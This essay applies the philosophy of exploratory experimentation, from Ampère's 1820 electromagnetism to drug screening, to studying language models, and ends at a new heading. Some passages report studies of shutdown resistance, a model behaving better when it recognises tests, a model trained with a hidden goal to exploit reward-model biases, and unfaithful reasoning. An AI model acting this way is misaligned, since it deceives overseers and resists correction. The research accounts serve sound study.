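# Exploratory experiments on systems without a theory: how to probe a new AI model whose mechanisms are unknown

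## What is an exploratory experiment?

An exploratory experiment varies conditions systematically to find regularities, without testing a specific prediction. A regularity is a rule of the form "in situations of this kind, such-and-such tends to happen". A hypothesis-driven experiment, by contrast, tests a claim stated beforehand. Historians and philosophers of science named exploratory experiments in the 1990s, drawing mostly on cases from physics and biology. The idea has since become of practical importance to people who study large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The builders of such a model know every arithmetical step inside it but often cannot explain why it answers as it does.

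*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an extreme imaginary case. An industry laboratory releases a model called the Newformer, which beats existing models on most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Independent laboratories confirm the scores, even on brand-new benchmarks. The Newformer is unrelated to the Transformer, the network design behind the leading language models of the day. It has no attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating each word to other words in the text. Some of its parts are non-differentiable, so researchers can't use ordinary calculus to trace how a small change inside it alters the output. The make-up of the training data is public, but training cost so much that no laboratory can afford to repeat it, including the one that trained the model, and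 scaled-down versions lack the original's interesting behaviour.

Researchers therefore cannot use most of their usual methods. They cannot retrain the model without one ingredient to see what it did, or study a small copy in place of the large one. Tools for inspecting the insides of earlier models do not work on it either. Holtzman and colleagues recall that a milder version of this happened when Transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and keep a running memory. Researchers had learned to visualize the gates that control this memory. Transformers have no such gates, so the technique did not work on them, and the field moved on without a full account of what the older models could do.

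Holtzman and colleagues would begin studying a new model, the Newformer, by looking for behaviour already familiar from older models. They would check whether, like its predecessors, it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many worked examples it needs in its input to perform a task at its best, and whether it tends to copy a sentence exactly when asked to paraphrase it. Spelling errors in the input made the output of earlier machine translation systems much worse, so one could also misspell the Newformer's input more and more and note where the output goes wrong. None of these tests requires looking inside the model. Benchmark scores are of limited help because they show how well the model performs but not what it does. Holtzman and colleagues compare relying on them to trying to work out the gears of a bicycle from figures on its performance. They propose asking first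 what a model does, then how it does it, and finally why.

The Newformer is fictional, though, so nobody can check whether the proposal would work on it. Better evidence comes from a real case in which people got from an observed effect to usable rules without a theory.

### Ampère in 1820

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire joining the two ends of a battery turns a nearby compass needle. Physicists across Europe easily repeated the experiment but could hardly describe what they saw, because they thought of forces as attractions and repulsions, and the needle's movement seemed to be neither. The historian Friedrich Steinle writes in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to his book on the episode, that they often needed half a page to describe a set-up of battery, wire and needle. They gave every position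 as a compass direction, and each description applied only to that one experiment.

André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris, had no laboratory and paid an instrument maker to work with him. He started in September and within days had a general rule for the needle. On 2 October he presented to the Academy of Sciences the text now available as Ampère's *Memoir* (English translation 2025). It opens with definitions, as a finished paper would. Steinle cautions against reading such papers as a chronological record of the research, because they are organized around concepts that the research itself produced. His own reconstruction rests on papers Ampère wrote during the research, which earlier historians had not known. The *Memoir* is still a good guide to what Ampère varied.

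Ampère varied whether the circuit was closed. With the wire attached to only one end of the battery, the needle kept its ordinary direction. It turned as soon as he closed the circuit and went back as soon as he broke it. He also changed the liquid in the circuit. With pure water the needle moved only slightly; when he added nitric acid, it moved further, and the water decomposed faster. From these comparisons he distinguished electric tension from electric current. Tension was his name for the state of an unconnected battery, which attracts light bodies and moves an electrometer. In a closed circuit the tension vanishes or nearly vanishes, yet that is when the needle turns. Acid makes the liquid a better conductor, which can only lower the tension, yet the needle turns further. The cause therefore had to be something other than tension, and he called it electric current. He defined the current's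 direction as the way hydrogen travels when the circuit decomposes water.

Ampère also varied the position of the needle. He laid one needle on the battery and held a second above or below the wire. When the second needle was above the wire, the two turned to opposite sides. When it was below, they turned to the same side and stayed almost parallel. He found one rule for all these cases. If an observer lies along the current, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head, the end of the needle that points north always moves to the observer's left. Textbooks taught this as the swimmer's rule well into the twentieth century. For a wire that runs north and south, the rule gives the following results.

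| Place of the needle | Direction of the current | The north-pointing end moves |
|---|---|---|
| above the wire | northward | east |
| below the wire | northward | west |
| above the wire | southward | west |
| below the wire | southward | east |

The experimenter can vary two features of the set-up, called factors: the position of the needle and the direction of the current. The effect of each factor depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Someone who moved the needle up and down but never reversed the current would have written a rule about "above" and "below" that fails when the current runs the other way. Ampère's "left of the current" reduces the four rows to a single if-then statement, but it uses a notion that nobody had before the experiments, in which left and right are defined relative to an imaginary body in the wire.

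The picture of the observer in the current also led Ampère to guess that the Earth is magnetic because electric currents circle inside it, and that every magnet owes its power to small circular currents. He could test this hypothesis, and spent a good deal of money doing so. About three weeks after he began, he could show that two spirals of wire attract each other when their currents run in the same direction and repel each other when the currents run in opposite directions. In the *Memoir* he describes the same behaviour in two straight parallel wires, one fixed and one free to swing. He distinguished this from ordinary electrical attraction because it stops when the circuit breaks, it occurs in a vacuum as in air, and the wires stay together once they touch. He added that he was only reporting these facts at that point, not trying to explain them.

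After this success he changed his way of working. He dropped the study of needles in all positions and went after a mathematical law for the force between currents. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, gives the form that Ampère eventually reached. Two short pieces of wire, of lengths *ds* and *ds′*, carry currents *i* and *i′* at a distance *r*, and the angles α, β and γ describe how they lie towards each other. The force between them is then

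*i ds · i′ ds′ · (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β) / r²*

In 1826 Ampère based the derivation of his formula on four experiments in which the forces had to cancel, so that a movable part of the apparatus stayed still. Unlike the earlier trials with needles, each experiment served a specific purpose in the argument for the formula. The experiments also relied on the idea of a current with a direction, which had come from those trials.

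It is harder to say how much exploration contributed to Ampère's success. Hofmann counts it as one factor among several, along with Ampère's philosophical convictions, his distance from the dominant school of French physics, and good timing. Six years earlier, private troubles and the hunt for a seat in the Institut would have left him little room for the work. The case shows that a few weeks of systematic variation could produce lasting rules and concepts, but not that exploring leads everyone to the same concepts. Michael Faraday, a laboratory assistant in London, took up the spatial puzzle a year later at about the point where Ampère had left it. He found that a magnetic pole can keep circling a wire, took this rotation as the basic effect, and went on to develop a physics of lines of force that was incompatible with Ampère's.

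### Steinle's account of the method

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, named this way of working exploratory experimentation. No specific theory drives it, and scientists typically practise it when they lack a theory or even the concepts to state one. Without those concepts they cannot yet run a test, because a test requires them to describe the set-up and the possible outcomes in terms that others can rely on. Such terms were missing in the summer of 1820. Steinle also insists that exploratory experimentation has its own guidelines and is not mere fumbling with apparatus.

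The philosopher Kevin Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, went through Steinle's case studies and drew four features from them:

1. The experimenter varies the conditions of the experiment systematically. Steinle regards this as the most prominent feature.
2. The aim of the variation is to find empirical rules, often in if-then form.
3. To state the rules, the experimenter frequently has to revise existing concepts or form new ones.
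4. The experimenter often looks for a set-up that contains only what the effect requires, so that the rule shows plainly.

Faraday's rotating pole is an example of the last feature, and he tried to trace the other electromagnetic motions back to it. The "often" in the list matters because Elliott describes a family of practices and gives no test that an experiment must pass.

Richard Burian independently introduced the term in the same year, 1997, while writing about the embryologist Jean Brachet, who studied nucleic acids between the 1930s and the 1950s. Elliott reports that Brachet and his co-workers interfered with the normal working of cells and looked for correlations between when and where nucleic acids were present and the changes that followed in the cell. Their method closely resembles Ampère's work with needles, although Ampère was looking for a spatial rule and Brachet's group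 for a biological one. Rose-Mary Sargent had already used the phrase "exploratory experiments" in the title of a lecture in 1995, but she was more interested in how experimenters develop techniques.

Elliott applied the idea to nanotoxicology, the study of harm from particles less than about 100 nanometres across. In 2005 a working group under Günter Oberdörster drew up a plan to measure some fifteen properties of such particles, from shape and surface charge to porosity and prior storage, because nobody knew which of them would predict harm. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, but that measure was already in doubt for nanoparticles, because they had found that a smaller mass can be as toxic as a larger one, or more so, if its total surface area is greater. Elliott counts this research as exploratory even though the researchers know they are looking for toxic effects. He argues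 that some of Steinle's physicists knew as much about the effects they studied, but not the rule for when and how those effects occur. This seems right, and it matters for work on language models, where a researcher may set out to study a particular kind of output, such as false statements, with no idea what causes it.

Exploration comes in degrees. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle, 2002) opens with a remark by the physician and philosopher Ludwik Fleck that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are, and that they become sharper as earlier experiments narrow the possible answers. Whether any experiment can be free of theory is disputed, but the definition of an exploratory experiment does not require it. Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, compare exploring an unknown space to an Arctic expedition,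 which nobody would send off without a plan and equipment.

### Language models as objects of experiment

A language model takes a text as input and produces a text as output. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, a random draw normally picks one, and the process repeats. Holtzman and colleagues write this as a function *M: X × R → Y*, where *X* is the set of possible inputs, *R* a source of randomness and *Y* the set of possible outputs. An experimenter who submits the same input fifty times will usually get some different outputs, because each answer is one draw from a distribution. Always taking the most probable continuation removes the randomness and in principle makes the answer repeatable, but it hides how often the model would have answered differently.

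The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter writes to obtain an output. Its influence can be large and hard to foresee. When OpenAI researchers introduced GPT-2 in 2019, they reported that the model would summarise an article if they added "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") after the text. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that any benchmark could have led to this discovery. People made it by looking at what the model wrote, and tested it on benchmarks afterwards. The context is the whole situation in which someone observes the model, including the prompt, the task, the instructions, the conversation so far, any tools the model can use, such as a search engine, and the sampling settings that govern the random draw. Each of these can be a factor in an experiment, as the position of the needle was in Ampère's.

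Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike a new prompt, it changes the numbers inside the model on which all its later outputs depend. An experimenter who compares behavior before and after fine-tuning is therefore, strictly speaking, comparing two models, rather than one model in two contexts, as when only the prompt changes.

Black-box probing is the study of a system through its inputs and outputs alone. Ampère was in much the same position, as he could connect the wire in various ways and watch the needle but could not see what happened in the metal. A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions in a system that produce a given behaviour, and mechanistic work explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Probing can guide this work. Researchers noticed in 2019 that Transformers copy names and phrases from their input, and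 later studies, which Holtzman and colleagues cite as an example for the field to follow, found particular components inside the network that do the copying. As this case shows, a system can lack a theory even when its equations are known. Researchers knew the Transformer's equations, but they could not tell from the equations of a single unit that the whole network would copy, much as no one can easily foresee waves from the properties of one water molecule.

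In 1988 the philosophers of science James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena, arguing against the common view that theories predict observations. As Feest and Devezer summarise the argument, theories predict phenomena, which nobody observes directly. Researchers observe data, which depend on the local and often peculiar conditions of the experiment. A phenomenon is a stable effect that recurs across ways of producing and measuring it. The angle of Ampère's needle on a given afternoon was a piece of data that depended on how far the battery had run down. In the trials with movable wires, he needed a glass case to keep draughts from spoiling the result. The phenomenon was that a current moves the needle's north-pointing end to the current's left. This held for a needle on the battery and for one beside the wire, and he could also move a needle at a great distance from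 the battery through a very long conductor.

With a language model, the data are the outputs from one set of prompts on one occasion and the labels someone gave them. These labels may show that a model gives in more often when a user sounds upset. Researchers can call this a phenomenon only if they find it again with other wordings, on other tasks and with another way of labelling. Woodward argued in 1989 that establishing that a phenomenon exists is a proper function of experiments, separate from testing theories about it.

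## How does exploring differ from testing a hypothesis about a mechanism?

Whether research is exploratory or hypothesis-driven is separate from whether it is behavioural or mechanistic. In behavioural work, researchers use only a model's inputs and outputs, while in mechanistic work they also look inside the model. They can explore or test hypotheses in both kinds of work.

| | Behavioural | Mechanistic |
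|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | reading a model's transcripts for odd behaviour | tracing which internal features lead to an answer |
| Hypothesis-driven | editing the prompt to check a suspected cause | removing a component to check what it does |

### A study for each combination

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda gives an example of exploratory work on behaviour. His team at Google DeepMind read through transcripts from the company's Gemini 3 model during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for some outputs and penalises others. The team chose these transcripts because they expected to find strange things there, and they did. Nanda doesn't describe what they found, so the example shows only how the team worked.

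In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead explored the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement that approximates what the neurons compute, using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a certain rhyme. For each prompt, the researchers computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

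One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", strengthened the answer "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, there was a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Nobody had to predict either route to find it. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that techniques for explaining opaque models are also useful for exploration, for instance as a source of hypotheses for cognitive science.

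The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing features in the original model. If the two-step route is real, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but leave the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and it did. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This part of the study tests a hypothesis about a mechanism. The way they applied the changes guarantees some agreement between the graph and the model, so they give most weight to the effect on the final answer, where agreement isn't guaranteed.

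An ablation is the same kind of test. The researcher removes a component that is claimed to cause a behaviour and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The component might be an attention head, a part of a Transformer that carries information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers have also tested refusals this way. They claimed that one direction in a model's internal activity, meaning one pattern across many neurons, controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, the model should comply when this direction is removed. Lindsey and colleagues got results consistent with such a direction, but suspect that it represents harm in general rather than refusal. So an ablation may not show what a component does, even when the result matches the prediction.

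Researchers can test hypotheses about a model's behaviour without access to its internals. Nanda's team investigated shutdown resistance, in which a model obstructs attempts to switch it off. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the blog post on which Nanda based his talk, justifies the test by arguing that anyone who understands why the behaviour occurs should be able to name a minimal change to the prompt that stops it. Other researchers have tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before its answer leads to that answer. They changed something in the prompt and found cases where the answer changed but the written reasoning never mentioned the change to the prompt.

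The Google DeepMind team thinks that designing a careful ablation takes much the same skill as designing a careful edit to a prompt. In both, the researcher has to think of everything else that could produce the predicted result.

### Predictions, surprises and stopping

*Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation* (Colaço, 2018) describes two groups that studied depression, one to explore and the other to test a hypothesis about a mechanism. Both used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse from a coil on the head induces a current in the brain. Menkes and colleagues (1999) were testing a hypothesis. They believed that in depression the left frontal lobe is underactive compared with the right, and predicted that slow pulses would inhibit the right lobe, restore the balance and relieve the symptoms. They gave patients and healthy volunteers a depression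 questionnaire before and after the treatment. The patients improved and the volunteers showed no change.

Levkovitz and colleagues (2009) used pulses that reach deeper. They assigned depressed patients to four protocols with different coils and strengths and rated their symptoms before and after, but did not predict how stimulation and symptoms would be related. They wanted to identify factors that might matter, so that later experiments could test them.

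Both groups fixed many things in advance, including the brain region, the equipment and the rating scale, but only Menkes and colleagues also specified which result would support their claim. The two halves of the Dallas study differ in the same way. To draw the graph, Lindsey and colleagues needed only a prompt and their tool. Before they suppressed anything, they also fixed the features' names and groups, so that they could not regroup them afterwards to suit the result.

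When researchers test a hypothesis, a surprising result counts against it, though not conclusively. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that every test also relies on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work, and that one of these may be wrong instead. When researchers explore, they often hope for a surprise, though it may still come from the instruments.

Lindsey and colleagues had such a surprise when they studied how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". They expected Claude to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They then tested the hypothesis that Claude was planning its rhyme there. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break,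 Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other position. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Claude does not always plan its rhymes or the tool misses some of the plans.

A surprise can also expose an assumption that nobody meant to test. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The tests had relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that the model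 behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. The correction needs checking too, since changing a model's internal activity can have side effects that look like misaligned behaviour.

It is also harder to decide when to stop exploring. A test ends when the planned observations are in, whatever they show, but an explorer can always vary one more thing. The Google DeepMind team therefore sets a time limit, usually two weeks. It then looks for an objective task that a real insight should help with, such as predicting the effect of an edited prompt, and moves on if it finds none. The limit keeps people from spending months on a curiosity, but it doesn't ensure that they find what is there. Stopping as soon as something interesting turns up also raises the risk of a false finding, because a long enough search will produce interesting patterns by chance alone.

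### Does exploration have to do without theory?

Steinle introduced exploratory experimentation as the opposite of theory-driven experiment. That description fits Ampère's first weeks with the needle and roughly fits the reading of the Gemini transcripts. It fits the attribution graphs less well, because Lindsey and colleagues relied on a good deal of theory about how Transformers are built and on the hypothesis that features are their basic units of computation.

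In 2005 the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall proposed a way around this difficulty by separating background theory from local theory. A background theory applies to a whole class of systems, as a theory of nerve cells applies to every region of the brain. A local theory describes the parts of one system and how they affect each other. In her view, exploratory experiments may use background theory but have no local theory. On this account, Lindsey and colleagues were exploring after all, because what they knew about Transformers and features applies to language models in general.

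Colaço argues that exploratory experiments can use local theory as well. Levkovitz and colleagues chose the prefrontal cortex because earlier research had connected activity there with depression, but this local theory was not detailed enough to predict what each protocol would do. For Colaço, an experiment is exploratory if its purpose is not to test a theory, however much theory went into planning it. A theory may supply auxiliary hypotheses about where to look and which tool will work there. If researchers find no effect at all, one of these hypotheses must be wrong, but the experiment is still not a test of them.

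One of the studies by Lindsey and colleagues supports his view. They examined a model that had deliberately been given a hidden goal. Its training text included invented reports about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these reports, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The researchers thus had a local theory of this model, and they knew from it which features to look for.

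They could not tell from it how those features would behave. The features turned out to be active almost whenever the model was in a dialogue. One was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. Suppressing the bias features changed what the model wrote. One invented bias favored answers that follow a requested poem with a second poem about the task, and suppression reduced the probability that the model would begin such an addition from about 48% to about 12%. After a question about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations urged the user to call 911, and 56% urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

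A defender of Franklin-Hall could reply that any theory not under test counts as background theory. Colaço answers that "local theory" would then be another name for the hypothesis under test, and the distinction between local and background theory would add nothing. He seems to be right, because the researchers' knowledge of the hidden goal was about one model and its history, which is far from what "background" usually means.

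Other philosophers question the contrast itself. Maureen O'Malley places exploratory and theory-driven experiments at opposite ends of a continuum. The couplet study supports her, because it began with an expectation, led to an unplanned discovery and ended with a test. Calling the whole study exploratory or theory-driven would hide these changes. But each step had a recognisable purpose, so the distinction is still useful for describing individual steps.

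In 2016, Jutta Schickore accepted that historians have described a real style of working, but asked what exploration contributes to knowledge that accounts of testing leave out. Her question is hard to answer for the couplet, because the best evidence that Claude plans its rhymes comes from an ordinary test, in which researchers suppressed features and saw the last word change. Exploration supplied the idea of planning and the place to intervene, but one could say that it matters little where an idea comes from.

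Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, take up her challenge with examples from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some searches there test a specific hypothesis about new particles or forces, while others look for any sign of new physics without one. Beauchemin and Staley first try to separate the two using criteria from the literature: an exploratory experiment tests no prediction from a prior theory, varies its parameters, helps to generate new concepts and uses theory only in certain permitted ways. They argue that such criteria either fail to tell the searches apart or leave Schickore's question unanswered. They conclude that whether an experiment is exploratory depends on its aim, not its procedure. The aim matters because it determines which risks of error the researchers should accept and how they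 should arrange the work.

In work on language models, too, suppressing a group of features is the same operation whether the researcher wants to see what comes out or has predicted "Sacramento", but the acceptable errors differ. Someone who is exploring can accept several false leads, since later tests will remove them, but may lose a great deal by overlooking the one effect that matters. For someone about to announce that a model plans ahead, a false finding is worse than a missed effect. Exploration therefore calls for different standards, which is also an answer to Schickore. Researchers who apply the standards of a test too early will discard effects they should have followed up.

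### Should researchers start with behaviour or with the mechanism?

Holtzman and colleagues argue for studying behaviour before mechanisms, because otherwise researchers do not know what a mechanism is supposed to explain. They define a behaviour as a function *B: X → F*, which takes an input from the set *X* and predicts some feature, from the set *F*, of the model's output, such as whether the text will get stuck in a loop. The function does not have to predict the whole output.

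Their main example is the copying that Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed in Transformers in 2019. Elhage and colleagues later studied when networks develop this ability, and in 2021 they found the attention heads that make it possible, now called copying heads. Work on copying heads led to the discovery of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues examined further in 2022. In the simplest case, when a word reappears in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it before. Induction heads can also continue more abstract patterns. They appear to be responsible for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

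The first step supports Holtzman and colleagues, because without the observation of copying nobody would have known to look for heads that copy. The next step started from those heads inside the network and led to an explanation of another behaviour. Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads perform several kinds of pattern matching, which gave researchers more behaviour to describe. This history suggests that the two kinds of work alternate and that behaviour is a good place to begin, but it is a single success, chosen to illustrate the argument.

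Holtzman and colleagues also describe a case where research on model internals went wrong. Many studies found that the lists of numbers large models use to represent words are anisotropic, meaning that they mostly point in similar directions. Several groups took this for a defect and tried to fix it. Later work suggests that it may not limit what a model can express, may come from the Transformer design itself, and may even help. The measurements were sound, but the researchers had not connected them to anything the model did badly.

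The argument for starting inside the model is that its outputs often do not suggest the right hypothesis. "Austin" is the correct answer whether the model works it out in two steps or has memorised a similar sentence, and a couplet can end in "rabbit" whether or not the model planned that word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tool to a microscope and want to examine the model with as few assumptions as possible. They expect that finding the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. If a researcher has to guess, the total effort is roughly the number of guesses times the effort of checking each one, and both can be large. When an attribution graph works, a trained person can see key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although validation may take longer.

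Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They believe they would not have guessed many of the mechanisms beforehand, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not register their guesses in advance or make a blind comparison. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model relates one word to another. Although they study the model's internals, they still start from a behaviour, because each graph traces how a particular prompt led to a particular output that somebody thought worth explaining.

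Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal for what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for AI safety, start with the simplest method and judge progress by results on a concrete task. The team said that progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and that the models' behaviour had become far more interesting to study. It also said that the tools reproduce a model's internal activity only with substantial errors, which show no sign of going away, and that networks partly compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the result of an ablation harder to interpret.

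The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, much like the replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used. For the first half of that year it tried to make the breakdown more accurate, and Nanda says he learned little from this. The team learned more once it tried the tool on actual tasks. Sparse autoencoders worked well when researchers had no idea what was going on and needed hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, for example, sparse autoencoders did not beat the difference between two prompts. So the best tool depended on whether the researchers were exploring or testing, even though all this work took place inside the model.

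One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. This objection is stronger against choosing problems by their expected benefit than against the time limit. The team does allow projects that begin with curiosity and only later look for a task to confirm the insight. Ampère found his rule for the needle within days, but the physics that Faraday developed from his rotating pole took far longer than two weeks, and it is hard to see what concrete task would have justified it at the start.

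### A comparison from drug research

Nobody has measured whether exploring or testing hypotheses yields more discoveries about language models, but people have counted the discoveries from two similar approaches in drug research. In phenotypic screening, chemists try many compounds on cells or animals and watch for a useful effect, without deciding how the drug should work. In target-based discovery, they first choose a molecule in the body, such as an enzyme, and look for a compound that acts on it. The most interesting cases are first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did.

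A 2011 study looked at how the 259 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2008 were discovered. At least among first-in-class small-molecule drugs, more came from screening than from chosen targets. A 2014 study by researchers at a large drug company extended the period to 2013 and found that more came from chosen targets.

| First-in-class drugs | Approved 1999–2008 | Approved 1999–2013 |
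|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules from a chosen target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics (drugs such as antibodies) | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
| Found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic screening | 33, of which 8 called phenotypic screening |

The counts disagree partly because their definitions differ. In the second count, phenotypic screening means testing a large number of compounds without regard to a target, and only eight drugs qualify. Another 25 were developed from compounds whose effects chemists already knew. The second count also includes the biologics in the target-based total, which brings that total to 78.

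Target-based discovery leads in the second count even among small molecules, by 45 to 33, so definitions explain only part of the difference. The second count also covers a later period, which matters because target-based methods became available only around 1985 and a target-based drug took a median of 20 years from first idea to approval. Many of the early ones had therefore not been approved by 2008. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985. We cannot tell from the totals alone how much of the shift came from new approvals and how much from classifying the same drugs differently.

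Another result from the first count fits the idea of exploring first. Among 164 drugs that followed an existing type, 83 came from chosen targets and only 30 from screening. Screening did comparatively well at finding new ways for a drug to work, while starting from a chosen target worked better once a way was known.

Both counts include only successes, so nobody can work out from them how often either approach fails. In phenotypic screening, unlike target-based discovery, the chemist has no hypothesis about a target and also watches the whole cell or animal. If screening has an advantage, it could therefore come from exploring, from observing behaviour, or from both.

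## In which situations should a new system be observed first?

Ampère had a wire, a battery and a needle to arrange, whereas a language model accepts any text up to some maximum length. If the limit is 2,048 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads) and there are 50,000 different tokens, there are more than 10^9,600 possible inputs. Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so they have to choose a sample of contexts, and every way of choosing will miss some behaviours.

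The choice also affects how much a regularity seems to explain. Holtzman and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the number of bits that a behavioural rule *B* reveals on average about the output of a model *M*:

*I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))*

Here *H(M(X, R))* is the uncertainty about the output before anyone consults the rule, and *H(M(X, R) | B(X))* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both depend on how often each input *X* occurs. If all strings are equally likely, nearly all inputs are gibberish, and a rule about how the model answers polite requests explains almost nothing. The same rule may explain a lot if the inputs come from real users. Researchers who report a regularity should therefore state which inputs they sampled.

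### Ordinary use

The most obvious situations to observe first are the prompts people already type. The model's responses to a sample of these prompts show how often a behaviour occurs in practice, and users bring up situations that researchers might not think of. In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik studied behaviour in a similar way, by recording what a person was doing at random moments over several weeks of everyday life.

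Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started from 700,000 conversations between users and Claude. They kept the roughly 308,000 in which the answer involved some judgement and used a language model to label the values Claude expressed, which produced a list of 3,307 values. Most of the common ones, such as helpfulness and professionalism, were unsurprising, but there were also rare groups such as "dominance" and "amorality". The researchers suspect that these appeared when users had got around the model's safeguards.

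This method can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 700,000 conversations will miss a one-in-a-million behaviour about half the time. A new model also has no users before its release. Researchers can give it questions that people asked older models, but people may ask for other things once they learn that the new model can do more.

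### What the developers trained the system for

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) chose which situations to test by asking what problem a language model learns to solve. Because a model first learns to predict the next token, they reasoned that it should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

One of these tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Any message can be decoded just by moving each letter back the same number of places. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

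Those scores are now out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did far better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. These percentages do not describe current models either, since o1 has had several successors. But the contexts were still worth trying on a new kind of model because they revealed a weakness that an average score would have hidden.

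McCoy and colleagues had a prediction, so their study was partly a test. But an explorer can use the same knowledge of training only to decide where to look, as Colaço allows. A classification by Holtzman and colleagues, which compares patterns in the training text with patterns in the output, shows what such an explorer may overlook. Some patterns occur in both, such as a summary after "TL;DR". Others occur only in the training text, such as the consistency of a very long story, which the models of 2023 could not maintain. Someone who studies the training text can look for both kinds. But many large translation models sometimes returned an empty translation, and nothing in their training text seems to have caused this directly, so reading that text would not have led anyone to look for it.

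### Situations without a task

A task limits what a model can sensibly write. Giving it no task lets researchers see what it tends to write when little in the context calls for a particular answer.

Anthropic observed two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other before it released the model in May 2025. According to the model's system card, a report on its tests, researchers gave the copies only a minimal instruction, for example that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They usually then thanked each other profusely and wrote about spiritual themes, and many conversations ended in emojis or near silence. In a set of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average.

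Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this, and a test with a right answer would probably not have revealed it. The pattern also appeared outside the open-ended set-up, within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where the model had a particular task or role.

The pattern's meaning for ordinary use is less clear. Each copy replies to the other, so a slight tendency in a single answer could grow from turn to turn, and researchers cannot tell from the end of a conversation how strong it was at the start. Open-ended situations also miss any behaviour that needs a trigger. If a model had a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, a conversation between two copies about consciousness would not reveal it.

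### A known behaviour in many tasks

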